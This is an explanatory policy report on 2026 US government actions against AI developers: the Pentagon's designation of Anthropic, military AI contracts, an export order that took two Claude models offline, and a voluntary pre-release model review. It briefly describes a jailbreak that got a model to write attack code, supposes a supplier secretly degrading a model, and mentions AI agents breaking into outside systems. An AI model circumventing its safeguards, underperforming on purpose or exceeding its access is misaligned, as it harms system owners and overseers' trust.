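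On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch.

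Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but they don't let it stop an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude to design a civilian airliner. Contractors had good reason to be confused in the meantime, because a court had blocked one designation but not the other. In July, the Air Force ordered its contractors to remove Anthropic's products, then reversed the order.

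Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026, at least ten times the most it could have earned from its Pentagon agreement. Most of that loss would have come from the boycott, which the government later stopped defending. But more than a hundred business customers had already contacted the company, worried about the designation, so even an illegal order can do damage before a court blocks it.

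### What the other companies signed

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the same day Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic. Altman later called the deal "definitely rushed". In a leaked message to Anthropic's staff, Amodei called OpenAI's announced safeguards "safety theater".

In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Oracle and the start-up Reflection. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* reports that the agreements allow "lawful operational use", and presumes that the other companies accepted terms like OpenAI's. The terms may differ, since one company told reporters that its agreement required human oversight in certain situations (Altoona Mirror, 2026). The Miami Herald reports that some of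 the companies hadn't yet signed formal contracts, and that hundreds of Google employees had urged their chief executive to refuse classified work.

The best public evidence about the terms is The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The news site sued for the records and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. They cover the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and later amendments.

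All four companies, including Anthropic, signed contracts to build prototypes for work ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". The contracts mention refining frontier models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks this language contradicts the companies' later promises about autonomous weapons. The wording is broad enough to include weapons, but it doesn't necessarily contradict those promises, because an autonomous system could also be a drone that delivers supplies.

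Besides delivering software, the companies agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, forecast the risks of their next models, and join exercises that simulate real situations. In return, they could receive briefings on military missions and threats. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how America's adversaries use AI. An amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated 27 February, lets the company place engineers with combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations.

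The contracts reveal less about what the military is forbidden to do. OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement bans use for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons and for high-stakes automated decisions. The government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. The Google and xAI documents contain no such section, but those companies may have accepted limits in their contracts for classified networks, which The Intercept was still waiting for.

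Two of the documents record a Pentagon request that OpenAI minimise how often its model refused military instructions. OpenAI and the Pentagon said these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such provision. Even so, the drafts suggest that at least one person at the Pentagon wanted changes to the model itself.

If OpenAI's description is right, the Pentagon accepted restrictions from OpenAI that sound much like the ones it punished Anthropic for keeping. OpenAI's clauses may ban only what the law or Pentagon policy already bans, though it would take the full text to know. If so, Hegseth could say he had obtained every lawful use and OpenAI could say it had kept its limits, but those limits would disappear if the law or policy changed.

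### Trump's new rules for contracts

In June, Trump made two of the Pentagon's demands general policy through NSPM-11. Section 2(c) covers a supplier's technical control over its product. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that companies need prior approval to "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system on which American forces depend.

This rule is reasonable for a weapon or a command system. It matters most when a company runs the model on its own servers, where the company could cut off access or replace the model with a new version. Claude Gov seems to have met the rule already, because Anthropic couldn't reach the deployed models and the Pentagon tested each new model before using it.

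Section 2(c) therefore wouldn't necessarily have prevented the dispute. A contractual ban on mass surveillance doesn't disable anything, and neither does a model's refusal of requests that it already refused when the Pentagon approved it. Such a model would be no worse than the one the Pentagon tested and bought, though an official might still argue that it is "degraded".

Section 3(b) goes further, directing the defence secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and other agency heads to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies in section 2. They must do so "to the maximum extent permissible by law", according to the White House. A single refusal shouldn't be enough, because the wording requires repeated conduct. But it doesn't specify how many incidents make a pattern, and an official could count each round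 of a negotiation as a separate incident.

Agencies can end the contracts in two ways. In a termination for convenience, the government no longer wants the work and normally pays for what the supplier has done. In a termination for default, the government ends the contract because the supplier broke it. The supplier may then have to pay the extra cost of a replacement, and the default looks bad when it bids for later contracts. A company that only asks for a restriction during negotiations hasn't broken a contract, so a termination for default should be hard to justify.

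A company that repeatedly helped an agency spy illegally would also show a contrary pattern of conduct under the provision, because Section 2 includes Trump's ban on using AI for unlawful surveillance. Officials would have to enforce the provision against a supplier that was doing what their own colleagues had asked.

Lin's ruling limits how far agencies can take section 3(b). They may stop buying a product because its terms don't suit them, but the First Amendment forbids them from punishing a company for public criticism, and a presidential memorandum can't authorise it. A company may find it hard to prove which of these has happened, especially if officials learn from this case not to express their anger on social media.

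### Who should decide?

The first argument for the Pentagon's position is democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, and Congress can cut off funding, but the public didn't elect Amodei. His company also can't see the intelligence behind an operation. If every supplier set its own rules for military use, commanders might have to remember that one model may be used to analyse a video but not to help choose a target, while another may be used for both.

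People could die while the military waits for a company's permission to use its model. Michael claimed that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company for permission to make an exception to one of its limits. Such a call would be absurd while a missile was approaching. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage limits, but someone has to grant exceptions if a limit allows them.

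The government's concern about trust is also more reasonable than its handling of the case. Companies train their models to refuse some requests, and testers can miss hidden behaviour, as the House committees warned about Chinese models. A supplier that considers a lawful operation immoral might secretly make its next model slightly less helpful for it. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute agreed that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the military depends on a product and the supplier reserves control over its lawful military uses.

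That is a strong argument for not buying Claude, but a much weaker one for stopping other companies from buying it. At the D.C. Circuit's May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could decline to buy the model if it didn't meet the government's needs (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). The Pentagon had several other suppliers, and Anthropic had offered to help with the transition. Civilian control of the armed forces puts elected officials in command of the soldiers, but it doesn't usually let them make a private company sell them whatever they want.

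The company that supplies a model may also know things about it that the Pentagon doesn't. An engineer who has seen the model mistake one object for another thousands of times is well placed to judge whether it should choose targets on its own. A system that bombs the wrong building does not help national security, even if officials supported its use. If a company risks its other business by warning the Pentagon about such problems, it will be tempted to keep quiet, and the Pentagon will learn less about the products it buys.

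About 15 outside groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, including former service secretaries, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Dean Ball, who had helped draft Trump's AI Action Plan, joined one of the briefs. Thayer filed the only one supporting the government. The briefs show that the objections weren't confined to Anthropic or to Trump's opponents, though they don't settle the law.

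Still, winning the right to set limits wouldn't have given Anthropic much power to enforce them, because it can't see what the military asks Claude Gov to do. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. Hegseth's six-month transition allowed the military to keep using it. Amodei told Bloomberg he didn't know whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in a strike that killed Iranian schoolchildren.

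A company that can't monitor how the military uses its model could learn of a violation from a leak, complain, and perhaps refuse to supply the next model, but the surveillance or attack would already have happened. Companies could get more control by monitoring military use or keeping the models on their own servers, but the Pentagon has good reasons to refuse both. Training a model to reject certain requests works without monitoring, though users can sometimes get around it and the model may also refuse legitimate work.

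Anthropic's refusal also didn't keep AI away from the uses the company feared, since the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. The break with Anthropic was incomplete too, because the NSA kept using Mythos. One company can keep its own product out of a weapon, but it can't set the rules for the whole military unless its competitors agree or its product has no substitute.

Congress could set those rules by banning mass domestic surveillance with AI and requiring a person to approve lethal attacks. These laws would apply to every supplier's models and wouldn't depend on a company discovering what its customer had done. They would also make Hegseth's preferred "any lawful use" clause much less dangerous, because the two uses that Anthropic refused to allow would be illegal.

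## Can the government stop a company from offering a model to foreigners?

In June 2026, three months after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the Commerce Department told the company that no foreigner could use its two newest models without a licence. Anthropic then switched the models off for everyone, including Americans, for 18 days. No court ruled on whether the order was lawful, and it is doubtful that export law covers ordinary users of a model that runs on American computers.

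### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of approved partners for defending software. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic protected it with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company set them to block many harmless requests as well, to leave a margin for error.

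Amazon researchers found a "jailbreak", a way around these safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Lutnick threatened criminal charges if it disobeyed (PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*). Wilful violations of export law carry up to 20 years in prison. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer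 Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an article by a law firm that represented one of the company's customers. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality that quickly, so it shut both models down worldwide but kept its older models online.

Lutnick may have wanted the model withdrawn from Americans as well as foreigners. Backlist reproduces a reporter's post in which Amodei tells him, "This means we can't have the model out", and Lutnick replies, "That's the point." A single repost is weak evidence, but if the exchange happened, Lutnick was using a rule about foreigners to take a product away from Americans, which export law gives him no power to do directly.

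On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He kept the restriction on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Four days later, he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. He wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), although no federal law required a company to get approval before releasing a model.

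By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupted more ordinary programming work. The company made four promises to the government as well:

- It would give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and assign staff to help them.
- It would report serious jailbreaks and misuse quickly, and share its findings about attackers before publishing them.
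- It would set up teams and provide computing power for joint security research.
- It would work with the government and its competitors on a voluntary security standard for the industry.

None of these promises concerns foreigners, although foreigners were the only people the order legally restricted.

### A letter to one company

Under most export controls, a company checks a public list to see whether it needs a licence to export its product to a given country, and applies for one if it does. Lutnick instead used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for a particular item. The requirement takes effect immediately and without public comment. The bureau had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but this was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier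 model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

The main advantage of such a letter is speed. If a model could help strangers break into power stations, taking months to write a regulation would be too slow. The disadvantage is that no one else can learn the standard from a private letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but don't have to sign off on these letters (S&P Global (2026)).

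Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which requires the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security, and to control their export. The section allows interim controls and lists a notice to a single person as an example, so Lutnick was entitled to use a letter. But the government is supposed to identify the technology first, through a process that involves several agencies and the public, and it is less clear that he could skip this step. Two Democratic and two Republican House members asked him on 18 June whether he had followed that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

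The other ground was a rule on military-intelligence end users, which lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the intelligence services of the armed forces of China, Russia or a few other countries. Chinese military hackers would obviously like to have Mythos 5, but Lutnick's order also covered foreigners with no apparent link to military intelligence, such as a nurse in Norway. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that there was public evidence of a risk from foreign military intelligence, but calls it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreigner, regardless of country or purpose.

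The government could have answered that spies don't sign up under their own names. According to the September advisory on distillation, Chinese companies were already hiding behind resellers, so a ban on Chinese users alone would have been easy to get around. But a spy can also get around a ban on all foreign users by using an American's account. The same reasoning would justify withdrawing the model from everyone, which an export rule can't authorise.

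### Does using a model export anything?

An export licence requirement applies only to activities that count as exports. These include sending an item abroad and "releasing" controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats such a release, called a deemed export, as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Lutnick relied on both definitions when he forbade Anthropic to send the models abroad or release them to foreigners in the United States.

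These rules fit the weights fairly well. An Indian engineer at Anthropic who works directly with the weights receives the technology itself, and copying them to a server in Frankfurt sends it out of the country. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the weights the "cleanest fit" for export law and thinks the order had at least a plausible legal basis. He also points out that restricting the weights could have kept away some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

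Ordinary users are a harder case because they never receive the model's weights or source code. When a lawyer in Toronto types a question, a computer in Virginia runs the model and sends back text. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department concluded that using cloud software from abroad isn't an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. According to Mayer Brown, companies relied heavily on these opinions, which were still on the department's website when Lutnick sent his letter.

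Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds two reasons to doubt that using a model "releases" it. In 2016, the bureau wrote that potential access to technology alone isn't a release. The rule on deemed exports also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs but people can't easily read. An American company can therefore give a foreigner in Ohio a finished program without making a deemed export, so it would be strange if letting him use a program on the company's own server counted as one.

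The government's best reply is that a foreign company can take something valuable from a model through distillation. But the rule excludes object code even though a skilled programmer can work backwards from it to something like source code. Distillation also requires a great many answers, and the order forbade foreigners from requesting even a single answer.

Rozenshtein suggests that the government could instead treat some of the models' answers as exports. The rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and certain hacking tools are controlled. Working attack code might meet that definition, but a summary of a lease wouldn't. To justify banning every answer, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too unreliable to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. It would also have to explain why Lutnick named the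 models in his letter and not the dangerous answers.

Anthropic could also have argued that its model falls under the export rules' exemption for software that is already widely available to the public. The *Harvard Law Review* essay considers this argument plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with the main objection, because a company can't easily claim both that it has published a model and that no user has ever received it.

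Congress has considered giving the department the power it claimed. On 12 January 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate remote access to controlled items as well as exports of them. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that the bureau did not at the time treat cloud computing services as exports. The bill was still pending in the Senate at the end of June.

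The House's vote suggests that most of its members thought the department lacked this power, though Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power that an agency already has. When Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced the Senate version, they said only that existing law "does not explicitly address" remote access (Office of Sen. McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025)). In November, when the department wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips abroad, it restricted the sale of the chips, as CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports. This suggests that the department wasn't confident it could regulate the renting itself.

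Biden's AI Diffusion Rule had made the same distinction, controlling closed weights but leaving foreigners free to use the models. Lutnick's order was probably lawful as applied to people who handle the weights, if he followed the right procedure. Applying it to the hundreds of millions of people who only type questions depended on a reading of the law that his own department had rejected three times.

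### The lawsuit that ended early

Legion LegalTech, an American start-up that makes software for lawsuits, built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. On 23 June, it sued the government in federal court in Washington and asked the judge to cancel the order. It claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that Lutnick had exceeded his powers under the export control and emergency powers laws (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)).

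Legion had to argue that Lutnick lacked the power to issue the order, not just that he had used it badly. Courts can usually strike down a careless or unexplained decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, but Congress exempted export control decisions from that law. A judge would therefore have had to decide whether using a model is an export.

No judge ruled on the order. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said that every company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". Courts can sometimes rule on a short-lived order after it ends if the same party is likely to face it again, but someone has to keep the case going. Anthropic had far more at stake than Legion and chose to negotiate. It was already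 fighting the government in two courts, and even a quick victory might have taken longer than 18 days.

The department can therefore send another such letter with no ruling against it. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate.

### Was the order justified?

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave the fullest public defence of the order. By his account, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. He said that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

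Anthropic had helped to make this case against itself by telling the world for two months that a model of this kind was too dangerous to sell. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who said that if a company keeps advertising its product as a weapon, "eventually a government takes you at your word". An official who hears that someone has broken such a product's safeguards can't know the same day whether the break is small or total. A pause of a few days while experts found out would have been easy to defend.

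The later evidence favours Anthropic. The company gave the same task to older and weaker models, and several, including China's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the attack code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but Kessler offered the committee no contrary findings. When members asked who had assessed the risk, he pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing centre. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

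The order was also badly matched to the danger. The jailbreak was a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and went only to vetted partners. Those partners were using it to repair software, and Axios reports that the loss set back allies' cyber defences. A jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, so nationality was a poor way to decide who was dangerous. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, called the order "cartoonish". He couldn't understand why an administration that favoured selling advanced AI chips to China would ban Britain from using America's best models.

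The charge of retaliation is harder to prove. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking skills. After meeting AI executives at the G7 summit in France that month, Trump said Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, although his Commerce Department was still blocking its models. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record for the earlier measures against Anthropic "slim" and found officials had illegally punished the company for its criticism.

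But that ruling concerned decisions by Trump and Hegseth, and Lutnick made this one. The complaint came from Amazon, which wasn't an obvious enemy of Anthropic, since it is a major investor in the company and supplies it with computing power. Lutnick also lifted the order once Anthropic had fixed the flaw and made its promises. An official worried about security would do that, but so would one who wanted to teach a company to cooperate. Hostility may have made officials quicker to believe the worst, but the public evidence doesn't show that it caused the order.

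Rasser thinks the lack of a procedure matters more than the motive, because even sound evidence needs a neutral party to check it. Without that check, the government is taking one technology company's word over another's. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had proposed letting the government block dangerous models, but only after an outside assessment and with protection against political favouritism. Lutnick used that power without an outside assessment or any such protection.

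### What foreign customers learned

For customers abroad, the length of the cut-off mattered as much as its cause. A cloud provider that promises 99.9% availability can be down for less than nine hours a year, and Fable 5 was down for 432 hours. Better engineering at Anthropic could not have prevented this, and a customer in Paris had no say in it and nobody in Washington to appeal to.

Allied governments already wanted their own models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a new European Union package meant to build up Europe's technology, and a plan by BAE Systems, Babcock, Thales UK and others for Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". These projects were under way before the order, so it can't have caused them. But it gave their supporters a much better argument, because Washington had now cut off an ally, as they had warned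 it might.

A British frontier model would take years to build and would probably still run on American chips, which Washington can also withhold. Customers who want independence sooner can download an open-weight model, and the best ones are Chinese. RUSI reports that Singapore's national AI programme is building on Alibaba's Qwen, and that Huawei is marketing DeepSeek in Africa and Latin America. By the late-2026 estimates, a customer who wants a model that nobody can switch off has to accept one about three months behind the frontier in general ability.

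Whether that is worth it depends on how likely another cut-off seems and how much harm it would do. Suppose the best American model is worth $1 million a year more to a foreign bank than an open one, and that losing it suddenly would cost $10 million. The bank should buy American unless it puts the chance of a cut-off in any year above 10%. If keeping an open model ready as a backup reduces the cost of a cut-off to $2 million, that threshold rises to 50%. Most businesses will therefore probably stay with American models and install a backup. A defence ministry or power grid operator has much more to lose, and may decide it can't depend on an American company at all.

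The order didn't change which country had the most capable model, so American leadership survived in that sense. It did more harm to the kind of leadership described in the White House's Action Plan, in which allies build on American AI and American companies set the world's standards. That plan depends on foreigners trusting that they will keep their access. Each time the government cuts them off from a model, it gives them a reason to rely on that model less, which reduces the leverage the government gets from controlling it.

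The order could also have hurt American companies at home. The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that it would scare investors and persuade Chinese-born researchers to return to China. Investors weren't put off for long, since Anthropic's share sale in November was the largest on record, according to the Associated Press. Researchers may be harder to reassure, because many of the leading AI researchers in the United States came from abroad, and for two weeks the order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models they had helped to build.

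Washington could reassure its allies fairly easily by publishing the grounds on which it would restrict a model, giving notice, and exempting friendly countries unless there was a specific reason not to. European law already gives companies some of this certainty by setting out the EU AI Office's powers to demand information about a model and test it. But when the House committee asked Kessler whether the bureau should concentrate on writing rules, he said he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

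## Is the government's voluntary review of new models a licensing system?

The review Trump set up in Executive Order 14409 isn't a licensing system. A licence is official permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal, and an American company can still release a new model without asking anyone. But the government has other ways to deter a company from going ahead. In June 2026, two weeks after the Commerce Department's export order led Anthropic to withdraw two models, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to 20 partners at officials' request.

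### What the order says

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Section 3 of the text published by the White House gave officials 60 days to build a classified test of how good models are at hacking and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. It can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run important infrastructure, to use the model early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners have the model to themselves, so the public may have to wait longer than 30 days.

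Developers can decline to take part in the review, but the NSA can still label their models. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, warned them: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The NSA doesn't have to tell a developer the result. But it can't test an unreleased model unless the company provides access, so a company that doesn't take part can probably avoid the label until launch.

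The order also says that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This means that section 3 gives officials no new power to block a model, but section 5 preserves their existing powers under other laws. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could therefore use export law against Anthropic ten days later without breaking the order. Section 5 also says that the order creates no rights anyone can enforce in court, so a company couldn't rely on the order alone to sue an official who treated the review as compulsory.

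Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand. That draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14. Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. David Sacks, who reportedly led the opposition, called the later cut to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases.

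The only other notable difference the lobbying firm BGR found between the two versions was that the signed order added the Commerce Secretary to the officials consulted. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and Vance's former counsel, thought Sacks had won a delay but "lost the war", because practically the same document had survived. The industry's main fear, that a voluntary system would later become mandatory, applied equally to both versions.

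### The unpublished framework

The White House said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the White House refused to disclose the contents. Officials showed the framework to more than ten companies on 4 August, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. Most public information about the framework comes from unnamed people who were briefed on it.

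Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reports that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. The executive order mentions only hacking, but "national security risks" could also include help with biological weapons, so the review may be broader than the order suggests.

Open-weight models are exempt, which is strange because testing before release is especially useful for models that nobody can recall afterward. The exemption matters more as American open-weight models improve. By Raschka's measure, Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, was about as capable overall as the best closed models from early June, when the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline. Ergo may be worse than Fable 5 at hacking, but the framework gives the government no way to check before release.

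The exemption spares American open-weight developers some work, and Chinese developers were unlikely to give the NSA their models anyway. But Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that some exempt developers worry customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

During the 30-day review, a company must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. These limits address a real danger, since an unreleased model was involved when OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems in the summer. But they could also slow research, which a review that only delayed sales would not do. If a model would double the speed of a company's research, going 30 days without it would set later models back by 15 days.

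Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release. The testers then see something close to the real product, but the company has little time to fix any problems they find. Submitting models this late also makes Sacks's claim about avoiding delays less convincing, because a company with a finished model has to wait for the review to end.

It makes sense to keep the benchmark secret, because a published list of hacking tests could help attackers, and developers could train their models to stay just below the threshold. But this doesn't justify hiding the definitions, the deadlines or the names of the officials in charge. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports a fear that companies left out of the briefing won't volunteer because they know too little about the review. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent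 advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the framework.

### One model from first notice to release

Suppose an American company finishes a closed model with strong hacking skills on 1 March. The table follows it through the process.

| Step | Can the company refuse? | What might refusing cost? |
|---|---|---|
| The company tells the government about the model | Yes | Officials may first hear about its dangers from a competitor |
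| The NSA decides whether the model is covered | No, but the company can withhold access until launch | The NSA may test and label the public version |
| Government testers use the model for up to 30 days, while the company limits its own staff's access | Yes | The company gets no help finding flaws, and officials may trust it less |
| The company and officials choose the early users | Yes | Officials may object to a customer after the launch |
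| The company releases the model to everyone | It can go ahead without approval | The Commerce Department may issue an export order, or agencies may stop buying from the company |

If the review takes all 30 days and the partners then have the model for 13 days, as they did with GPT-5.6, the public gets it on 13 April, 43 days after the company finished it. Under the May draft, the same model could have been held back until 12 June.

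The order sets no penalty for refusing, so the company has to guess what would happen if it refused. Suppose it loses three times as much money from a day offline after launch as from a day's delay before it, because customers already depend on the model. An 18-day shutdown like Anthropic's then costs as much as a 54-day delay. The company should therefore accept a 13-day delay if it thinks refusing would bring at least a 24% chance of such a shutdown, but the full 43 days only if it thinks the chance is at least about 80%. This makes a short review much easier to keep voluntary, because companies need little pressure to accept it.

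Taking part also has risks. The Congressional Research Service says officials may ask probing questions about a model's design and training data. It warns that collecting such details in federal computer systems could make those systems a target.

### Who approved GPT-5.6's customers?

OpenAI had been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before the order against Anthropic, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Altman discussed the model with Lutnick on 24 June. He told OpenAI's staff the same day that only a small group of partners would get it at first, according to Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati in The Information. The preview began on 26 June. The August framework didn't exist yet, so neither side had a settled procedure to follow.

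The public evidence does not show that Lutnick personally approved each customer. Quartz (2026) quotes a memo in which Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Fortune (2026) also describes the first users as approved by the government. OpenAI's public announcement said only that the company had told the government about the partners' participation. None of these accounts identifies Lutnick as the official who approved the customers.

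On the day OpenAI's preview began, Lutnick did approve a list of organisations that could use Anthropic's Mythos 5, so people may have confused the two cases. Altman's memo is still good evidence that someone in the government had a say over OpenAI's customers. Altman had a reason to blame officials for an unpopular delay, but inventing their role would have been risky while he was negotiating with them.

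The government asked for these limits even though OpenAI's tests hadn't put the model, called Sol, in the company's highest category of hacking risk. Sol found the beginnings of attacks on Firefox and Chrome but didn't produce one that worked. Officials haven't published an explanation. They may have had other evidence or wanted to be careful so soon after Fable 5.

On 8 July, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the government had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone the next day. The official was right about the law, but the claim that companies alone decide is hard to reconcile with Altman's description of officials approving customers.

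OpenAI went along with the arrangement but said it shouldn't become the long-term default. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* points out that the delay gave rivals time to court the business customers OpenAI wanted. The harm was probably limited, since the preview lasted 13 days, about as long as Altman had expected.

### The testing centre

The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, had access to unreleased models before the executive order. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, and the department said it had renegotiated the two earlier agreements to reflect Trump's AI Action Plan (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). The June order therefore mainly added the NSA's secret threshold,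 the 30-day window and the government's role in choosing early users.

The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reports more than 40 evaluations by the centre. The centre has probably evaluated fewer models than that, because it can test the same one several times. The Standing calls all of these evaluations a "public track record", but the 2024 agreements didn't require the centre to publish its results.

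In June, the administration told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while officials carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre still wasn't publishing in November. It had also lost two directors that year. Collin Burns, who used to work at Anthropic, held the job for four days in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, was filling in as director.

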